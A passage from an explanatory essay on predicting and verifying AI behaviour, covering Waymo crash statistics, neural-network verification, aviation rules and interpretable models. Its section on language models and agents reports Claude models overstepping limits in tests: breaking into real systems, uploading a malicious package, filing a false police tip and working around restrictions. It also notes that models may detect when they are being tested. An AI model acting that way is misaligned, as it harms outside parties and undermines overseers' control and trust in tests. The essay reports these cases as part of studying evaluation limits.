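Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven that far. Its Safety Impact page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This doesn't establish the death rate, because Waymo's main figures combine deaths and serious injuries in one category. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes in that category than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 instead of 58.

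Three crashes is a small number, so luck could be part of the explanation. The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to records with failures, and after three failures the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 7.75/*n*. For Waymo that is 0.03 crashes per million miles, against a human rate of 0.21. Even at that upper bound, the cars' rate of these crashes would be over 85 per cent lower than the human rate.

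Whether Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with the human one depends on the number of miles and the difference between the two rates. The total distance Americans drive doesn't appear in the formula. Waymo explain this in their reply to the common objection that their cars have covered under a hundredth of one per cent of the about 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year.

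There are better reasons for caution. The benchmark leaves out freeways. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. The improvement is also uneven. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted.

Waymo's claim is unusually easy to audit. Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the crash reports it used, which it must file with the federal road safety agency, so another researcher can redo the comparison. The comparison provides statistical predictability without requiring anyone to explain why a car braked on a particular occasion, and it is strong evidence of how the cars perform on the streets where they have been driving.

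### When the population changes

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the conditions for the rule of three: the trials must be independent, with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. The last condition often fails in practice. Suppose the bank tested its network on 3,000 applicants, all with salaried jobs, and found no mistakes, which gives a bound of 0.1 per cent on its error rate. The following year the bank starts lending to the self-employed, who make up 10 per cent of its applicants.

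The test contains no information about self-employed people, so the network might get every one of them wrong. The bound on the overall error rate is now 0.9 × 0.1 per cent + 10 per cent, or 10.09 per cent, which is a hundred times weaker than before even though the network hasn't changed. The true rate may be much lower, but the old test can't show that.

Waymo's record has the same limit. The cities it covers get no appreciable snow, so the record puts no bound on the risk of driving in a blizzard. The software also changes, and strictly speaking each new release is a new system that has driven no miles. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether a release is safe enough before it goes on the road, then uses the crash record to check that process.

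The test cases may also not be independent. Three thousand near-copies of one application are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Once mortgage brokers learn which details help an application, the applications they send will no longer resemble those in the test. The accuracy figure that Article 15 of the AI Act will require can be affected by all these problems, so a deployer needs to know which population it describes.

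### Proving a limit for every input

Formal verification aims for worst-case predictability. An engineer chooses a set of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, then tries to prove that every input in the first set produces an output in the second. Such a proof doesn't depend on how often each kind of input turns up.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through the calculation instead of a single number. Recall the loan network:

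score = max(0, *i* − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.5)

The bank approves applicants who score 0.2 or more. We consider every applicant with an income *i* from 0.8 to 1 and a debt *d* from 0 to 0.3.

- Income minus debt is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1, so the income unit gives between 0.5 and 1.
- Debt minus 0.5 runs from −0.5 to −0.2. It is always negative, so the debt unit gives 0.
- The score therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.

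The bank will approve every applicant in this range, including any it has never seen. This also gives each applicant case-level predictability, because they can check that their numbers fall in the range and know the decision before applying, without understanding the network.

Interval arithmetic often gives much looser answers than this. Consider max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x*), where *x* lies between −1 and 1. The answer is always 0, because the expression subtracts a number from itself. But each half can be anything from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic treats the halves as if they varied independently, even though both depend on the same *x*. It combines the smallest first half with the largest second half, then the reverse, which gives a range from −1 to 1.

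The loan network avoids this problem because, in either unit, a higher debt can only lower the score and a higher income can only raise it. In most networks, an input raises the output through some units and lowers it through others, and the errors build up over many layers until the interval is too wide to be useful.

One remedy is to write the bounds in terms of *x* instead of as fixed numbers. When *x* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *x*) lies between the lines *x*/2 and (*x* + 1)/2. The difference between the two halves is therefore at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2, which is 0.5 whatever *x* is. By the same argument, it is at least −0.5. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still not exact.

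The other remedy is to split the problem into cases. If *x* is negative, both halves are 0, and if *x* is positive, both halves equal *x*. The difference is therefore exactly 0 in both cases. However, each unit can double the number of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limited early attempts to verify networks. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

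### Reluplex and the hardness of the problem

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a program that avoids most of the splitting and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It looks for a counterexample, an input in the chosen set whose output breaks the limit. If it can show that there isn't one, it has proved the property.

The program treats the value entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate numbers, which may be temporarily inconsistent. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the method to image networks, describes how the algorithm repairs these inconsistencies and splits a unit into cases only if it has to. Suppose the program is looking for an *x* between −1 and 1 that makes max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x*) at least 0.5. It might start with *x* = 0, a first term of 0.5 and a second term of 0. The first term is wrong, because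 max(0, 0) is 0, so the program raises *x* to 0.5. Now the second term should also be 0.5, but correcting it brings the difference back to 0. Each repair undoes another, so the program splits on the sign of *x* and finds no solution in either case. In a large network, many units never need to be split.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots on avoiding collisions. The prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 units. Each network receives five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. They checked ten properties, including that the system should never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

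Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard puzzles. In one of these, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause is a statement such as "A or B or not C". An engineer can encode the puzzle in a network by making each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause above, the unit max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network also computes *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for each input, which is 0 only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities 0.

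Nobody knows a quick way to solve every 3-SAT puzzle, so nobody knows a quick way to verify every network. This is a worst-case result, though, and the networks that people want to verify may be easier.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers measure progress at an annual contest called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three of the tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with about two minutes allowed per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the prototype networks do not meet every requirement.

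The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It puts straight lines above and below each unit, as in the example above, tunes their slopes and splits into cases where the bounds are still too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Its results on five sets of questions show how uneven the difficulty is:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
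|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. VGGNet16 is about two thousand times larger than the vision transformers in the contest, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than max(0, *x*), although those in the contest have only two or three layers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer questions, also left out any that a simple method could easily answer.

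Most of the image questions are about robustness, meaning whether the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to, say, 1/255 of its range. A proof of this rules out some kinds of tampering, but it covers only pictures very close to the original and doesn't show that the original answer was right. The vision transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so a network can be provably robust and still often be wrong.

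Verifiers also have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, and often the only evidence against it is a counterexample found by another tool. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, far more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT made ten errors on other questions. The vision transformer set is poorly suited to catching false proofs because the α,β-CROWN team had also left out most of the images with known counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that the organisers counted as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check, which would make these claims much easier to audit.

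The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results in the main track. Its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Building a strong verifier may soon take little effort, which makes independent checks of its output more important.

A proof about a network may also not hold for the software that runs it, because most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round. Suppose a bank subtracts an applicant's debt from their income and lends if the score is at least 0.2. An applicant with an income of 0.3 and a debt of 0.1 should score exactly 0.2 and get the loan. But in the arithmetic most computers use, 0.3 − 0.1 comes out as 0.19999999999999998, so the bank refuses. For this reason, the organisers check counterexamples on one fixed version of the software, and they concede that another version could give a different verdict on borderline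 cases. A bank can guard against rounding errors by proving a slightly stronger property than it needs, for instance that the score stays above 0.21.

### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation is the field where regulation applies most directly to proofs and tests of learned components. For conventional aircraft software, engineers break written requirements into smaller ones until each piece of code has a stated purpose, but a network's weights have no such purposes. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 2021 review by an industry standards committee, examined how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

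In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes the evidence it looks for when assessing neural networks. An applicant should state what the system is for and the conditions in which it may operate, then show that the data represent those conditions, that the network performs well on cases it didn't learn from, and that it still performs well under small disturbances. EASA has not required readable networks or complete proofs. After approval, the operator has to watch for declining performance and for changes in the incoming data. This monitoring addresses the problem of the changing population, since a test result remains useful only while someone checks that the conditions still match the test.

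EASA also want an explanation, but one "fit for the safety and operational context", so a pilot and an investigator might receive different ones. The agency sort AI by how much it does alone:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision.
- Level 1 assists a person.
- Level 2 makes some decisions or takes some actions under a person's oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

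EASA already apply their first two guidance papers to real certification projects through "special conditions", which are requirements written for a particular product when the general rules don't fit. General rules are still being developed. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for Levels 1 and 2, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to adapt them to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A draft guidance paper from June 2026 extends the work to Level 3, where EASA note that the human user may not be present. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for each area.

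In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to start with lower-risk uses and to treat networks that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning in service. The distinction matters for testing because a network that changes every day never builds up a record for any one version. American and European engineers are also writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, which SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish in June 2026.

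Formal proofs can provide some of this evidence for narrow components. Collins Aerospace gave VNN-COMP three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The questions include whether the estimate moves in the expected direction as the readings change, and whether it stays in a sensible range. Seven tools settled all 62 questions, proving 45 and refuting 17. The 17 counterexamples would show an engineer which situations to fix or exclude. When nobody can verify a component, a designer may be able to put a proven guard around the network, though this has drawbacks.

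### Language models and agents

A proof requires a precise statement of what the network must never do, such as "never approve anyone whose debt exceeds their income". "Never give harmful medical advice" is not precise enough, because whether advice is harmful depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next. If a chatbot's network were small enough, an engineer could prove that it never produces a particular sentence, but the chatbot could still express the same advice in countless other ways.

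The sentence classifiers at VNN-COMP show how far researchers have got with language. They judge whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, or whether a medical question is risky. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. Researchers reword a sentence in several ways, draw a box around the resulting points and check whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same answer. The winning tool found counterexamples for 662 of 1,080 boxes. Some of these may be harmless, since a point in the box need not match any sentence a person could write. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that produced the numbers.

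Prediction from tests has made more progress. An average benchmark score poorly predicts whether a model will succeed at one new task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues therefore rate the tasks as well as the models. They define 18 scales for what a task demands, such as quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. A language model rates each task on every scale, usually from 0 to 5. The researchers then use the tested model's pattern of successes and failures to estimate its ability on the same scales.

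Suppose a model usually succeeds at tasks up to level 3 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in verbal comprehension. It will probably fail a tax question rated 4 for quantitative reasoning and 2 for comprehension, and the ratings suggest that the quantitative reasoning is too hard for it. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program to predict success from these demand ratings, and found that it worked well even on new kinds of task. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to select a small part of a benchmark, so that evaluators can test a model at lower cost.

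This is progress towards case-level predictability, but it has two weaknesses for a regulator. The ratings come from another language model, whose mistakes carry over into the forecast. The scales also measure only ability, so a forecast that an agent will probably succeed in updating a database doesn't cover what else it might do along the way, such as bypassing a restriction.

For conduct of that kind, evaluators have to count harmful actions in tests. If an agent completes 30,000 test tasks without a seriously harmful action, the rule of three implies that such actions occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, that bound still allows 100 harmful actions daily. The bound also assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in testing, and researchers have found signs that some models can detect when they are being tested.

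A model's actions during a test can affect systems outside it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

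A second report makes it harder to blame the incidents on the faulty set-up alone, even though breaking into systems was the assigned task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't detect and report it until two months later.

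Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders while the company improves its controls. But many customers' agents use the live web, so a clean record in the closed tests will be weaker evidence of how those agents will behave.

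## Models simple enough to read

A bank could avoid much of the trouble of explaining a neural network by using an interpretable model, whose whole calculation a person can follow. Lenders and doctors used such models long before neural networks were common, and computers can now fit them to data much better than people can by hand. They are often nearly as accurate as the best alternatives on tables of data, like the answers on a loan application, but they are usually far less accurate on photographs and free text. People who can read a model also don't always notice when it is wrong.

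### Working out an answer by hand

A scorecard assigns points to facts about a person and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. A 22-year-old gets one point for being between 18 and 24, and a second if they have two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance. A short table converts the total into a risk, which is 73.1 per cent for a score of 2. A computer program used past records to choose the facts and their points.

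A rule list is a series of if-then rules. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if they are aged 21 to 23 and have two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
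4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

If both earlier arrests count as offences, the 22-year-old fits the second rule.

A person reads a decision tree by following its tests from branch to branch until they reach an end point, which gives the decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that anyone can trace a decision this way, but that trees become large and cumbersome when there are many inputs. A tree with five levels of yes-or-no questions has at most 32 end points, while one with twenty levels can have over a million. A reader can still trace a single decision through twenty questions, but can't see what the tree does as a whole.

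An additive model has a separate curve for each input. The reader looks up the person's value on each curve and adds the results. Some versions also have terms for pairs of inputs, which the reader looks up on a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, works through an example for a passenger on the *Titanic*, using a constant and three maps:

−0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.920

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^1.92), turns this total into a 13 per cent chance of survival. The passenger died. Almost all of the total comes from one map, so a reader who doubts the prediction can check that map first.

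However, an additive model can also be too complicated to read. The best-known kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average of 2,278 components in EBMs fitted to real data. Koike argues that an EBM's curves are often too jagged for experts to check against what they know. His alternative allows only 15 smooth hills and valleys. It was about as accurate as an EBM on the *Titanic* data, but on a bicycle hire dataset its typical error was 66, compared with 49 for an EBM that included interactions between pairs of variables.

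### Replacing the loan network

Suppose the bank replaces its two-unit network with a single rule: approve if *i* − *d* is at least 0.2, where *i* is income and *d* is debt. The network approves applicants when

max(0, *i* − *d*) − max(0, *d* − 0.5) ≥ 0.2

If debt is 0.5 or less, the second term is 0 and the two methods agree about everyone. Above 0.5, the network also subtracts *d* − 0.5, so it approves only when (*i* − *d*) − (*d* − 0.5) is at least 0.2. The income each method requires is therefore:

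- simple rule: *i* ≥ *d* + 0.2
- network: *i* ≥ 2*d* − 0.3.

Picture every possible applicant as a point in a square, with debt along the bottom and income up the side. The two boundaries separate at a debt of 0.5 and an income of 0.7. The network's boundary is steeper and reaches the top of the square at a debt of 0.65, while the simple rule's reaches it at 0.8. The applicants the two methods disagree about lie in the triangle between the boundaries. Its base is 0.8 − 0.65 = 0.15 and its height is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so its area is

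½ × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.0225

or 2.25 per cent of the square. The simple rule approves everyone in this triangle and the network refuses them. For example, an applicant with an income of 0.95 and a debt of 0.7 has a difference of 0.25, which is enough for the rule, but the network subtracts another 0.2.

Real applicants aren't spread evenly over the square. At a branch that lends to many young doctors, who have good salaries and large student loans, the methods might disagree about far more than 2.25 per cent of customers. The bank would then need to know whether those customers repay. If they usually do, the simple rule is more accurate as well as easier to read.

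The rule also makes the bank's legal duties easier to meet. With it, unlike with the network, an extra 0.1 of debt always cancels 0.1 of income, so the bank can compare factors in the way the CFPB describes. If the bank publishes the rule, applicants can work out the decision before they apply, though some may also use it to manipulate the result.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the most influential case for readable models in a 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argues against making high-stakes decisions with a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow) and then using a second method to explain it. If an explanation matched the black box's calculation completely, a bank could use the explanation instead, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model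 in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a loan applicant can't tell which group they are in.

Even if an explanation matched every one of a model's outputs, it could still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal record, so the simple model could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it.

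Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than simpler models. The rule list above uses age, sex and the number of earlier offences, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The longer questionnaire also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of answers, a form with 130 answers has a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

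This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may appear, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The result shows that courts gained little accuracy from a long, secret questionnaire, at least in that county. But Rudin also cites other studies in which readable learned models predicted reoffending about as well as complex learned ones.

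A 2018 competition is closer to the loan example. FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the contest's Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. This was one dataset, and Rudin had a stake in the result.

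Readability can improve accuracy. Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. But the team could see what the simpler models were doing, which helped them find errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

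Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so a bank would at least have to try a readable model before dismissing it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But by reading a rule-based model trained on the same records, researchers found a strange rule that having asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

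The pattern was real, because the hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home without the care that had kept the earlier ones alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably picked up the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could see.

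In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues returned to these records with an additive model that included pairs of inputs. The effect of asthma appeared as a separate term, which doctors could inspect and then correct or delete. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because test patients from the same hospitals would have had the same intensive care, and the asthma rule would have predicted their outcomes well. Finding the mistake required a readable model and someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

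Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of editing in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They fitted an EBM to an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. It correctly identified 89.0 per cent of the men who had had one, but only 75.4 per cent of the women. In the fitted model, sex affected the result partly through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of about 4 percentage points, because other answers carried some of the same information. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to about 1 point.

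Setting a separate threshold for each sex produced a result just as fair as editing did, and it also worked on a model that nobody could read. But editing let the researchers see where the gap came from.

### Accuracy on tables in 2025 and 2026

Readable models now have stronger competitors than when Rudin wrote her essay. For years, boosted trees such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost usually performed best on tabular data. They combine hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Newer competitors include tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. A bank can give TabPFN a table of past loans and their outcomes, plus a new application, and get back a probability. The weights don't change, so no part of the model is specific to the bank. *TabPFN Through The Looking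 Glass* (2026) found some orderly structure inside these models but describes their processing as opaque.

Three comparisons from 2026 give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on answers from 442,067 people. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* covers 40 datasets of various kinds. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, tests 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. All three report AUC, which for loans is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

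| Study | Readable model | Best boosted trees | Best foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues, heart attacks | 0.843 (EBM) | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, 40 datasets | 0.919 (EBM) | 0.917 | Not tested |
| Baesens and colleagues, loan defaults | 0.715 (logistic regression) | 0.750 | 0.764 |

In the heart attack study, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of model. When the researchers removed two answers that tend to follow a heart diagnosis, every model's performance fell by about 0.05. The ten models then differed by less than 0.005. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score a group of people, while one foundation model took over 19 minutes to score the same group.

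EBM's lead on the 40 datasets comes from the 16 artificial ones. On the 24 real ones, LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001, which hardly matters in practice.

The loan study is the most relevant to a bank, and it shows the largest gap. But its readable model was logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight, and Baesens and colleagues didn't test additive models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that additive models predict much better than logistic regression because real risks rarely rise or fall in a straight line. An additive model might therefore close much of the gap on these loans. The most accurate model, TabPFN-3, also had a fault that AUC doesn't measure: it underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1. A bank that used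 TabPFN-3's raw estimates to plan for losses would set aside too little money.

Leaderboards can make small differences look large. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked models on 51 datasets with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model that leads another by 400 points should beat it about 91 per cent of the time. Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model that always lost by a tiny amount would still have a very low rating. TabPFN-3, the winner of the loan study, also has stronger rivals on this leaderboard. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported a rating of 1,626 for TabPFN-3 and 1,676 for its own model, which ranked eleventh.

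Models simple enough to read sometimes perform much worse than more complex ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), a decision tree scored 0.448 on one dataset and XGBoost scored 0.638, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Rudin's 2025 essay attributes the usual closeness in accuracy between simple and complex models to noise. Two people can fill in identical loan applications, and one repays while the other loses their job. No model can use the form to tell them apart, so a more complex model can gain only so much. Rudin wrote that complex networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. Less than a year later, TabPFN-3 beat the best boosted trees by 0.014 on loan default, which is a noisy problem. The gain is small, but it might be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

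### Many good models, different answers

When data are noisy, many models usually perform about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one's. If the best model misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants and the margin is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model of that type that misclassifies at most 11 per cent.

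Rudin uses this set to explain why accurate readable models are so common. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. If the set is large, it contains neighbourhoods of similar good models, and a large enough neighbourhood is likely to include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which researchers can prove this before they find the simple model.

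In the loan example, if applicants were spread evenly over the square, the simple rule would disagree with the network on 2.25 per cent of them. Even if the network were right about all of those applicants, the rule's error rate would be only 2.25 points higher. So if the network were the best model, a margin of 2.25 points would be enough to include the simple rule in the set.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that Rudin hasn't shown that these sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models in every field. They add that even if a simple model exists, finding it may take too long. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found some support for this concern, since the methods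 designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train. Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model is worth the extra work. Crook and colleagues agree that the stakes can justify the work, but want a fair comparison, in which engineers spend as much time and skill on explaining the black box as on building the simple model.

A large Rashomon set has a drawback for the people being judged. Suppose two models each make the wrong yes-or-no decision about 100 of 1,000 applicants. If their mistakes don't overlap, the models disagree about 200 people, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The bank could defend either model as 90 per cent accurate, but for a fifth of its applicants the decision would depend on which one it had picked.

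Something similar may have happened in the heart attack study. The EBM and the foundation models had almost the same AUC, but their predictions correlated at only 0.83, compared with about 0.99 between the EBM and the tree-based models. The researchers trained the models in a way that put their probabilities on different scales, which could explain part of the lower correlation. The rest would mean that some people's estimated risk depended on the choice of model.

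Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. Both the loan network and the simple rule refuse an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.6. To be approved with the same debt, the applicant would need an income of 0.9 under the network but only 0.8 under the rule. Each figure is a faithful explanation of one model, but neither depends only on the applicant's finances. More complicated models may even differ in which inputs they use.

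Rudin acknowledges that a small change in the data can make an algorithm produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. Applicants can therefore rely on a readable rule only until the bank retrains the model.

On the other hand, the bank can choose among the models in the set, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests picking one with other good properties, such as fairness. A bank will also find it harder to use accuracy to defend a model that harms one group if an equally accurate model would have done less harm.

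### Images and free text

Scorecards, rule lists and additive models need inputs that mean something by themselves, such as a person's debt. The brightness of one pixel has no such meaning. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, nearly every pixel changes while the scene stays the same. Words are a little better, but "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an additive model with a separate curve for each word can't capture that.

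Researchers spent decades designing meaningful inputs for images and language by hand. Crook and colleagues point out that networks that find their own features now do far better, even at tasks people find easy, because people can recognise a face or understand a joke without being able to write down how they do it. In a 2025 essay, Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate these fields and attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so extra complexity can keep improving the result.

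Some researchers have tried to make part of an image network readable. Rudin's 2018 essay describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. People can follow the addition but can't read the network that computes the similarities. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that traces of ordinary JPEG compression could mislead these comparisons.

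Another approach makes the network describe the image in named concepts before it decides. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues did this for knee X-rays. The first part of the model estimated features such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the second part used only those estimates to grade the arthritis. A doctor who disagreed with the estimate for bone spurs could change it and see the new grade.

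But the estimates can contain information that their names don't suggest. Suppose the first part of a bank's model reads an applicant's letter and passes one concept, "stable job", to the second part as a probability. The probability might be 0.80 for people from one district and 0.81 for people from another. An auditor would read both as "probably stable", but the second part could use the difference to treat the districts differently.

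Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, both concepts are false, so they should not help. The model still did better than chance because the exact probabilities it assigned to the concepts contained other information about the image. Restricting each concept to yes or no leaves less room for leaks but also discards the network's confidence in each one.

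### Do readers catch mistakes?

Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to help staff notice when a system goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants to test whether readable models help people notice such errors.

The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two inputs or eight. Some could see how the model weighted each input, and others could not. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in people's behaviour came from what they could see. Participants first guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

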